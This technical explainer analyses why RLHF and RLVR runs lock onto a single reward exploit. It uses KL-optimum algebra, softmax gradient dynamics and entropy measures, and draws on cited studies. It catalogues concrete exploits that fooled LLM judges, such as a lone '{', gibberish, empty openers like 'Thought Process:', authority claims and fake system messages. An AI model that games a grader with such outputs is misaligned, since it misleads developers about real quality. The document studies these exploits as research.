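# Why an RLHF run settles on one reward exploit, and whether more exploration reveals others

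## Reward exploits, the training loop and ways to measure variety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers also run reinforcement learning with other sources of reward, such as another language model that judges responses or a program that checks mathematical answers against known ones. Training on tasks with checkable answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

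The model being trained is usually called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The starting policy is the model when reinforcement learning begins. The scorer, which can be a reward model, a judge or a program, is often frozen, meaning that it does not change during the run. It also makes mistakes. A reward exploit is a recognisable type of response that the frozen scorer rates highly although it is bad by the developers' intended standard. One scorer can have many exploitable flaws, yet a run often ends with the policy repeating a single exploit.

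### A bracket and a template

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers. A program first compared each response with the reference answer. Such programs reject many correct answers that are written differently from the reference (45° for π/4, for example), so a small language model rechecked the responses the program rejected. The researchers had fine-tuned this second model for the task, which raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

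In a training run by Huang and colleagues, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations in which nothing looked wrong. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o, regrade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Its scores did not jump with the reward, and they fell steeply towards the end of the run. Most of the responses that caused the gap between the two scores were either a single character, such as "{", or a long run of meaningless characters. For example, one problem asked for the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, which is 0.3, and the policy answered "{". The judge used in training produced a chain of reasoning in which the answer was the set {0.3}, a set with one element was equivalent to that element, and the response was therefore correct.

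The policy's best average on mathematics benchmarks in this run was 55.6%. That was barely above the 55.0% reached with the program alone, and below the 57.3% reached with the same judge before fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning had improved the judge's test scores. Reward also diverged from GPT-4o's grades on a second mathematics dataset at around step 400, and on a set of general science questions after about 200 steps.

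An older case comes from RLHF itself, with a reward model trained on human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and varied how strongly each policy optimised the reward. Labellers compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the policies' summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

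The over-optimised summaries share a template. Posts about a landlord who will not repair a fridge, a roommate who keeps a friend's rent and an employee who watches Netflix all day produced nearly identical summaries. In each, somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", the words "negatively effecting" introduce the consequences, and the text ends in "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues point out that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the post.

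Exploits can be much less obvious than either of these. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that did well under LLM judges by producing adversarial outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark.

### One training step

A step begins with sampling, in which the training software draws a batch of prompts and the current policy writes several responses to each. The run with the bracket used 1,024 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of 8,192 responses. The frozen reward then scores every response. A judge that only accepts or rejects gives 1 or 0, while a reward model trained on preferences gives a number on a continuous scale.

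The algorithm next turns each score into an advantage, which is how far the response scored above or below a baseline, such as the average score of the responses sampled with it. An optimiser then updates the policy's weights to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses with a positive advantage more probable in their context, and those in responses with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch, and the loop repeats.

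The frozen reward is the only part of this loop that carries information about quality, so among responses to the same prompt, an accepted bracket receives the same reward as an accepted proof. The loop also scores only sampled responses, so an exploit that the policy never writes receives no reward, even if the judge would readily have accepted it.

Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward, and compares each response's reward with that prediction. PPO also limits the size of each update. The objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2.

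Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the limit on updates and drops the value function. That saves a good deal of memory, since the value function is typically about as large as the policy itself. The baseline is instead the average score of the group of responses to the same prompt. For a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

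A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, and every token of the response receives this same value. Because a response has only its neighbours for comparison, GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO runs do, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

Suppose a group has 8 responses and the judge accepts one. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7, is 0.354. The accepted response has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each of the other seven has about −0.35. (Dividing by 8 instead of 7 would give 2.65 for the accepted response.) If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response has an advantage of only 0.54. If it accepts all or none, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.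 A lone success on a hard problem is therefore strongly reinforced, whether it is a correct solution or "{".

Many runs add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is a charge for moving the policy's distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the starting policy, and a coefficient called beta sets its price. Stiennon and colleagues subtract it from the reward; GRPO in its original form puts it into the training loss. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for having it. It encourages the policy to explore and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in its own training. (Reward and penalty together also define an ideal policy towards which training pulls.)

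In practice the penalty is often weak or absent. *DeepSeekMath* set beta to 0.04, and Huang and colleagues set it to zero. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the penalty out, and cites work that found better performance and broader exploration without it. That finding is hard to reconcile with the first of the two reasons from 2020, partly because "exploration" can refer to quite different kinds of variety.

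### Token entropy and exploit entropy

The measure that researchers report most often is token entropy, the average uncertainty of the policy about its next token. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes it, for position t of a response, as a sum over the whole vocabulary:

H_t = − Σ_v π(v | q, o_<t) log π(v | q, o_<t)

Here q is the prompt, o_<t is the response before position t, and π(v | q, o_<t) is the probability the policy gives to v as the next token. H_t is zero when one token has all the probability, and it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size when all tokens are equally likely. Averaging H_t over positions and sampled responses gives a single value for the policy. Entropy collapse is a fast fall in this average towards zero early in training, caused by the update rule.

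Exploit entropy applies the same formula to a different list. Take the responses that exploit the reward, sort them into types, and let p_k be the share that belongs to type k:

H_exploit = − Σ_k p_k log p_k

Token entropy can be high even when exploit entropy is zero. For example, a policy could answer every problem with fresh random characters, drawn evenly from the 95 printable ones on a keyboard, with one token per character. Its token entropy would be log 95, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which is very high for a language model. No two responses would be alike, but they would all rely on a judge that accepts gibberish, so there would be only one exploit and the exploit entropy would be zero.

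Now suppose a policy picks evenly among five fixed 20-token strings, each of which starts with a different token and exploits a different flaw. Only the first token is uncertain, so the average token entropy is log 5 divided by 20, or about 0.08 nats, which would look like collapse on a training curve. But the exploit entropy is log 5, or about 1.6 nats, the maximum for five types.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide real data for the calculation in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and a KL coefficient of 0.01. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and divergence from the reference model surged despite the KL penalty. On 5,000 new questions, the final policy answered with only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time. "Let's solve this problem step by step." accounted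 for another 3%, and eleven similar phrases made up most of the rest. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

If each distinct string counts as a separate exploit, that policy's exploit entropy is about 0.27 nats, equivalent to roughly 1.3 equally frequent exploits. It would be 2.56 nats if all thirteen phrases were equally common. The figure depends on how exploits are grouped, though. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sort exploits into 14 families and put all such openers into one, which reduces the entropy to zero. They also treat gibberish as one family, although they generate new random characters for every problem. Grouping responses by the flaw they rely on seems better for learning what is wrong with a judge, since thirteen wordings of an empty introduction would probably need the same repair.

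Token entropy still carries some information. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that it correlated strongly with the diversity of responses during training on mathematics. Those experiments measured variety among responses in general, not how many separate exploits a policy uses.

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of token entropy. They argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that correctness is a property of a whole response, and that a policy can keep its token entropy high by spreading probability over many different wrong answers. They propose effective entropy, which counts only responses that the verifier accepts. This is an improvement for mathematics with a sound verifier. It fails for exploits, because the verifier accepts those too, and a policy producing endless accepted gibberish would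 score well. Fu and colleagues also caution that effective entropy depends on how many responses the verifier accepts as well as on how varied they are, and they evaluate the number of distinct solution strategies separately. Similarly, someone has to sort the responses by exploit and count how many distinct exploits there are.

### What a single run leaves open

Mode collapse occurs when a policy's responses concentrate on one or a few kinds of output. It need not involve an exploit; a policy that always solves equations by the same correct method has also collapsed. Lock-in is the narrower and more troublesome state in which one exploit dominates a run and the policy samples the others too rarely for training to reinforce them. Lyu and colleagues planted all 14 of their exploit families in the starting policies of their main experiment, but in each run where exploitation developed, only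 one or two families took hold.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the policy in the run with the bracket missed exploits that would have earned more reward. Huang and colleagues later tested their judge with 13 types of fake answer on 471 problems. It accepted claims of authority ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct") 35.0% of the time, texts posing as system messages 32.5%, bare symbols 29.5% and random gibberish 10.6%. The policy had mostly used the last two types, but each rate is an average over several strings, and a single string can do much better than the average for its type. When Lyu and colleagues tested single strings on the same judge, it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, so the bracket seems to have been a fairly good exploit. Gibberish seems to have been a poor one, unless the strings that the policy had learned to write worked better than random ones.

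When a run ends on one exploit, that exploit may have been the only one the policy could reach. There may also have been several, with training settling on the one that earned the most reward. Or the policy may have kept the first exploit that earned enough reward and left better ones unused. The reward curve climbs and stays high in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

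## Why the objective and the update rule favour one exploit

The training objective gives every possible policy a value, so there is a best policy, and simple algebra shows how that policy divides its responses among several exploits. A real run may never reach it. The update rule determines how the policy changes during training, and along the way one exploit can take a far larger share of responses than it has in the best policy. Researchers have blamed both the objective and the update rule for collapse, and the two explanations lead to different conclusions about what a KL penalty can do.

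### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y. With reward R(y), reference model π_ref and KL coefficient β, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the policy that maximises J, move the reward inside the logarithm:

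J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

With this definition the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

β log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this well-known result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out how much variety the optimal policy has.

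Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses, but it cancels when one probability is divided by another. For two exploits A and B,

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp( (R(A) − R(B)) / β )

Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and A scores 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1 the exponential factor is exp(5), or about 148, so B makes up less than 1% of the exploiting responses. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 268,000. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, where a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

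If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so their relative odds are the same as in the reference model for any β. A smaller β increases the total probability of the rewarded responses but doesn't change the odds between them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe reinforcement learning at this optimum as a filter that removes rejected responses without changing the proportions of the accepted ones.

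The type of reward decides which of these cases applies. A reward model's continuous scores nearly always differ slightly between two exploits, and a small β magnifies the difference. A judge that only accepts or rejects gives accepted exploits and correct responses the same reward, so if the reference model writes ten correct solutions for every accepted "{", the best policy does too.

### How far the objective explains collapse

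GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a run can lose variety even if the optimisation works perfectly. They put this strongly in the abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, writing that the objective induces collapse "by construction" and "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

The argument is convincing when rewards differ and the penalty is weak. It also shows when a rare exploit should displace a common one. By the odds formula, A and B are equally likely at the optimum when

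β = (R(B) − R(A)) / (log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B))

Below this value of β, the policy favours the option with the higher reward, and above it, the option more likely under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this with a small artificial policy over 100 tokens. One rewarded region had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy did change its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

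Suppose the reference model writes exploit A 100 times as often as exploit B, and B scores 0.5 higher. The best policy favours B once the penalty coefficient β falls below 0.5/log 100, or about 0.109. At β = 0.2 it still writes A about eight times as often as B, but at β = 0.04 it writes B about 2,700 times as often as A. With the weak penalties that developers tend to use, the objective therefore strongly favours the exploit with the highest reward, even if the starting policy hardly ever produces it. The objective does not explain why such a run would stay on a mediocre exploit.

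The argument that the objective favours one exploit is weaker when the exploits earn equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues call an optimum diverse only if all high-reward responses have a high probability, so by their standard the optimum is collapsed if the reference model already strongly favours one answer. But the objective preserves this imbalance rather than causing it. If the reference model writes two exploits at odds of 2:1, the best policy keeps those odds, which are too even to count as lock-in.

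The derivation above uses the usual "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. Some implementations of GRPO may in effect estimate the "forward" divergence instead, which averages over the reference model's responses. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that case too. Its formula is different, but equal rewards still leave the reference odds unchanged among responses that the reference model can write.

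An experiment in the same work shows that there is another cause. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally if the format was correct. They repeated the training with several KL coefficients and random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, and the others on 2.

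The odds formula cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, since equal rewards should have preserved the base model's preference for 1. It could explain the others only if the base model had hardly ever answered 2 to begin with. In the artificial policy, by contrast, training followed the formula closely: an answer that the reference model made 15 times as likely as an equally rewarded one was still 15 times as likely at the end. The language model's runs must have departed from the optimum on the way. (GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, MARA, which adjusts the rewards so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum.)

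Without a KL penalty, as in the run with the bracket, the objective has no single optimal policy. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the plain objective depends only on the total probability of accepted responses. A policy that always writes "{" and one that divides its responses evenly among ten accepted exploits both have an average reward of 1, so both are optimal, as is any mixture of the two. The explanation for why such a run settles on one exploit therefore has to come entirely from the update rule.

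### Why gradient steps widen a lead

The simplest model of the update rule gives every response its own adjustable number z_i, called a logit. The policy turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Let r̄ be the average reward and a_i = r_i − r̄ the advantage of response i. A small increase in z_i raises the probability of response i and lowers all the others in proportion to their size. The net effect on the average reward, per unit of increase, is p_i r_i − p_i r̄, which equals p_i a_i. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to this effect, so in the limit of very small steps

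dz_i/dt = p_i a_i

The softmax function's denominator is the same for all responses, so log(p_i/p_j) is simply z_i − z_j, and therefore

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) base their explanation of collapse on this law. The key factor is p_i, which appears because only sampled responses affect the update. Of two exploits with the same positive advantage, the more common one gets more reinforcement, so its lead grows.

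Other update rules lack this probability factor. A multiplicative update multiplies each probability by exp(η r_i), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each step changes log(p_i/p_j) by η(r_i − r_j), so the odds between two responses with equal rewards stay the same. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) compares the two kinds of rule in simple games and attributes the slow recovery of a neglected action under softmax gradients to the extra factor.

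Starting from the reference model, n multiplicative updates produce a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(nηR(y)), which is the KL optimum for β = 1/(nη). Each further update therefore produces the KL optimum for a smaller β. Ordinary gradient steps stop following this sequence of optima as soon as two equally rewarded responses have different probabilities.

A multiplicative rule is noisy when estimated from samples. It has to treat rare and common responses alike, but rare ones are sampled less often, so each sampled response's update must be divided by that response's probability. The update for a response with a probability of 2% would be multiplied by 50 whenever it appeared. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in the softmax gradient, which makes sampled updates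 less variable but leaves common responses with their extra reinforcement.

The probability factor can favour the worse of two responses for a long time. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran exact gradient ascent, without sampling noise, on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best action after 100 steps. With starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy first moved towards the action worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

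This follows from the law. In the second case, the average reward at the start is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the slightly worse one has an advantage of 0.751. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the slightly worse one, so the worse action's lead grows. A multiplicative update with the same step size of 0.4 would put the best action ahead after 41 steps.

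### Two exploits with equal rewards

A small example shows how large the effect can become. Suppose exploits A and B both have a reward of 1, and the starting policy writes A 4% of the time and B 2% of the time. Everything else is a single action with a reward of 0 and a starting probability of 94%, and there is no KL penalty.

Let V be the pass rate, the share of responses that the judge accepts. It is also the average reward, so both exploits have an advantage of 1 − V and the law becomes

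d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(1 − V)

Li and colleagues derive the same expression, up to a constant, for a policy with separate parameters for each prompt. It has an exact solution. Write w = exp(z) for the unnormalised weight of an action, with starting values of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.94. Two quantities then stay constant during training:

1/w_B − 1/w_A = 25

w_A × w_B × w_rest = 0.000752

The first is constant because 1/w_A and 1/w_B fall at exactly the same rate. The second is constant because the changes in the three logits always add up to zero. Rearranging the first equation gives the lead directly:

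w_A / w_B = 1 + 25 w_A

For example, when w_A has grown to 0.15, the lead is 4.75:1. The first equation gives 0.0316 for w_B, and the second gives 0.159 for the weight of everything else. Exploits make up (0.15 + 0.0316)/0.340 of all responses, or 53%. The table continues the example. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Responses that exploit the reward | Share of A | Share of B | Lead of A | Exploit entropy (nats) | Time |
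|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 2% | 2:1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 53% | 44% | 9.3% | 4.75:1 | 0.46 | 14 |
| 98% | 94.5% | 3.6% | 26:1 | 0.16 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 101:1 | 0.06 | 450 |

Multiplicative updates would keep the ratio of A to B at 2:1 in every row. When the two exploits together made up 98% of responses, A would account for about 65% and B for about 33%.

At first, B has a positive advantage, and its share rises from 2% to almost 10% while both exploits displace ordinary responses. After that, A can grow only by displacing B, so B's share falls. Someone who looked at the policy's responses halfway through would see both exploits increasing and could reasonably but wrongly expect both to last.

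Much of the concentration also happens when there is little reward left to gain. Between the last two rows, the average reward rises by less than two percentage points, while the lead almost quadruples. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics problems. If even one of eight sampled solutions is correct, the policy would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway. Most updates go to such problems, where they reduce the variety of the policy's solutions but can hardly extend the range of problems it can solve.

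GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes little difference here. For a large group, it multiplies every logit change by the same number, so training follows the same path at a different speed. The lead would still be 4.75:1 when exploits made up 53% of responses.

The example simplifies a great deal. A language model has no separate logit for each exploit, and a change that makes one response more likely also affects others, including responses to other prompts. Real runs also estimate the gradient from a limited number of samples. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with GRPO on three correct outputs, and the output with the highest starting probability eventually ended up with nearly all of the probability. This result agrees with the law, but it is weaker evidence about language models because their responses share weights.

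### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues go further than the example and describe collapse as "inevitable" under expected-return maximisation, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm. In a conference slide, *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, Sinha, Elango and Liu add that "no restoring force exists".

The part about algorithms is wrong when rewards are exactly equal, because a multiplicative update maximises the same expected reward without changing the odds between the responses. The abstract also states that log-odds change linearly with the difference in reward. That is the rule for multiplicative updates, and it implies no divergence between equally good responses, whereas the theorem in the body of the paper (the gradient law given above) does imply divergence.

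With ordinary gradient steps, equal rewards and no penalty, any lead keeps growing, and in the limit the model produces only A. Sinha and colleagues are right about this direction, but the odds do not grow exponentially as they expect. The advantage, 1 − V, shrinks towards zero as exploits make up more of the responses, so the updates that widen the gap between the exploits shrink too. In the example, the log-odds change fastest when exploits make up a little over half of all responses. Late in training, the odds grow only with the square root of time, so each doubling takes about four times as long as the one before. Going from 26:1 to 51:1 takes about 83 units of time, and going from 51:1 to 101:1 takes about 325.

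Lochab and colleagues make a similar mistake when they argue that the divergence keeps accelerating. In their formula, the advantage of a correct response is constant, but in GRPO it falls as more responses in the group are correct.

A finite run can therefore end with one exploit only modestly ahead. If A and B start at 3.3% and 3.0% instead of 4% and 2%, A leads B by only about 2.3:1 when exploits make up 98% of responses. Whether a run without a penalty looks locked in depends heavily on how unequal the exploits were at the start and how long training continues after the reward levels off.

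The early leader does not always win when rewards differ. In the example with three actions, the action worth 0.9 had the larger initial value of p_i a_i but eventually lost, although Sinha and colleagues write that these initial values determine the winner. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent always reaches the best reward eventually, and that the remaining shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t. This rules out exponential growth in the winner's lead over all the other actions together.

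The claim about entropy bonuses and KL penalties has a more basic problem. The proof covers only the plain expected reward. Sinha and colleagues say that the law holds regardless of such terms "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding either term changes the objective. With a KL penalty, the law keeps its form if the reward r_i is replaced by

r_i − β log( p_i / π_ref,i )

and the advantages are calculated from these adjusted rewards. The adjustment lowers the reward of a response that has become much more common than it was in the reference model, by more than it lowers the reward of one that has grown less.

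This is a restoring force. In the row of the table where A leads by 26:1, with the starting policy as the reference model and β set to 0.1, the adjusted reward is about 0.68 for A and 0.94 for B. The average over all responses is about 0.69, so A's advantage has become slightly negative while B's is about 0.25, and the next update shrinks A's lead. At the optimum, exploits make up 99.9% of responses and the odds of A to B are back at 2:1.

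With an entropy bonus of coefficient α and no KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to exp(R(y)/α), so A and B end up equally likely, however unequal they were at the start. Using both terms gives odds between those of the reference model and even odds. If α and the KL coefficient β are equal, odds of 2:1 in the reference model become about 1.4:1.

Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with an entropy bonus converges to this optimum from any starting policy, and that no action's probability falls to zero on the way. Their result applies when every action has its own logit and the gradient is exact. It also holds for a KL penalty if the reference model gives every response some probability, because a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus adding a fixed β log π_ref(y) to each reward. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular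 MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the convergence result, under further assumptions, to policies whose logits are linear functions of given features. Large neural networks are well outside what these theorems cover.

Even with a KL penalty, the optimal policy can be as concentrated as any collapsed policy when rewards differ and β is small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every action a probability above zero. The premise is true, but it doesn't rule out collapse, because some of those probabilities can be as small as 10⁻⁴³.

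Sinha and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they write that regularisation terms "only oppose" collapse and soften its effects. That fits their experiments better. In one of them, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarded outcomes, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, and then almost all of its samples ended at the outcome with 35 paths. A bonus on the entropy of whole paths would make every path equally likely at the optimum, which gives odds of 5:1. The run went well beyond that. So an entropy bonus can fail to prevent collapse in practice, although the experiment can't show that a stronger bonus would also have failed. (Sinha and colleagues propose IPS-GRPO instead, which divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group.)

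A weak KL penalty can fail in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.01 in the run that ended on "Thought Process:". With that coefficient, the adjusted rewards at the 26:1 point are about 0.97 for A and 0.99 for B. B has the larger advantage, but A is so much more common that its lead keeps growing. The optimum still has odds of 2:1, and exact gradient ascent would eventually return there. A real run would probably stop long before that. It also estimates the gradient from samples, and by then the policy may write B too rarely for the correction to work.

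## How falling entropy removes alternatives from the samples

Most runs make rare responses rarer, which researchers usually track through token entropy. Entropy tends to fall fastest at the start of training, often before anyone has checked what the policy is learning.

### The covariance rule

Take one position in a response. Let p_i be the probability of token i there, and let Δz_i be the change that an update makes to its logit. A small update changes p_i by p_i(Δz_i − m), where m is the average of the logit changes weighted by probability. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

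ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p_i, Δz_i)

The covariance is positive when the logits of already likely tokens rise most. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine this formula with the policy gradient update, in which the logit change Δz_i is proportional to the token's probability p_i times its advantage a_i. Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do.

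The formula also holds for whole responses, so it applies to the example with exploits A and B. Consider the entropy over three options: A, B and everything else. At the start, 94% of responses earn nothing and both exploits are rare, so reinforcing them spreads probability more evenly across the options. Entropy rises from 0.27 nats to 0.94 by the time exploits make up 53% of responses, then falls to 0.25 at 98% and 0.06 at 99.9%. Exploit entropy falls the whole way, so a policy can be losing one of its exploits while its overall entropy is still rising.

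Language models in mathematics training usually start on the falling part of this curve, because their more probable answers are more often right. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and calculated the covariance for each prompt, treating a whole response as one action. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell quickly, and stayed positive afterwards. It was also higher for easy prompts than for hard ones.

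*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared the formula with 44 changes in entropy between neighbouring checkpoints from 11 runs. The formula gave the right direction for 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in size. This is weaker support than it looks, because the test appears to use the logit changes that actually occurred, so it mainly confirms that the approximation holds between neighbouring checkpoints. The claim that advantages drive those logit changes rests more on a comparison by Cui and colleagues of two curves with similar shapes.

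The rule also failed when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave responses random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. A random advantage has no covariance with probability, so entropy should have stayed constant, but it fell. They attribute the fall to the limit on update size, which the formula leaves out.

### How fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy lost over 2,400 gradient steps disappeared in the first 200, and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy on held-out problems followed the same timetable, with 76% of the gain in the first 200 steps. Cui and colleagues found that one curve fits the two quantities closely:

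R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the accuracy, H is the token entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy cannot rise above b − a. With a and b estimated from the first 36 training steps, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

A policy may not need to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level of about 0.37. Accuracy kept rising and ended slightly higher than without the bonus (45.4% against 45.0%). Cui and colleagues limit their curve to runs without such measures and note that other training set-ups have shown different patterns.

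The curve is also weak evidence about runs with exploits, because Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, and R is real accuracy. Once a policy has switched to "{", entropy and accuracy can fall together.

Other runs have lost entropy at a similar pace. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the entropy of a language-model agent that answers questions with a search engine fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Verma took these two values from logs and interpolated the curve between them. An entropy of H is equivalent to a choice among exp(H) equally likely tokens, so the agent's effective number of choices at each position fell from 1.21 to 1.07. Verma reports that the agent's responses to the same question became alike and that learning stalled.

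An entropy of 0.070 nats per token is equivalent to a choice among 1.07 equally likely tokens, and these small uncertainties add up over a response. A response of 500 tokens has a total entropy of 35 nats, equivalent to about 10¹⁵ equally likely responses, so the policy will hardly ever write the same long text twice. But it loses unlikely branches, such as the exploit "{", which starts with a token that almost never opens a solution.

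### Positive advantages and clipping

When the policy samples a token with probability p and advantage A, the update changes that token's logit in proportion to (1 − p)A. The logit of every other token v, which has probability p_v, changes in proportion to −p_v A. A positive advantage therefore raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse. Jin and colleagues argue that positive advantages cause entropy collapse because the policy mostly samples, and so mostly reinforces, tokens that are already likely.

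They tested this by training on only positive or only negative advantages, and they also varied the limits on the update ratio. Accuracy in the table is the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Token entropy after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Band 0.8 to 1.2, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Band 0.8 to 1.2, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
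| Band 0.8 to 1.2, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper bound raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower bound reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower bound raised to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No bounds | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 60, which fits the argument but also shows that it is incomplete. With very large groups and one update per batch, both kinds of training would push the probabilities for a given prompt in the same direction, because raising the total share of accepted responses is the same as lowering the share of rejected ones. The difference must come from factors this case leaves out, such as small groups, repeated updates on the same samples, and different weights for easy and hard prompts.

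When a group has only eight responses, reinforcing the accepted ones takes probability from everything outside the group, including other exploits that the judge would have accepted. Suppressing the rejected ones has the opposite effect, so it makes even exploits that the policy has never tried more likely.

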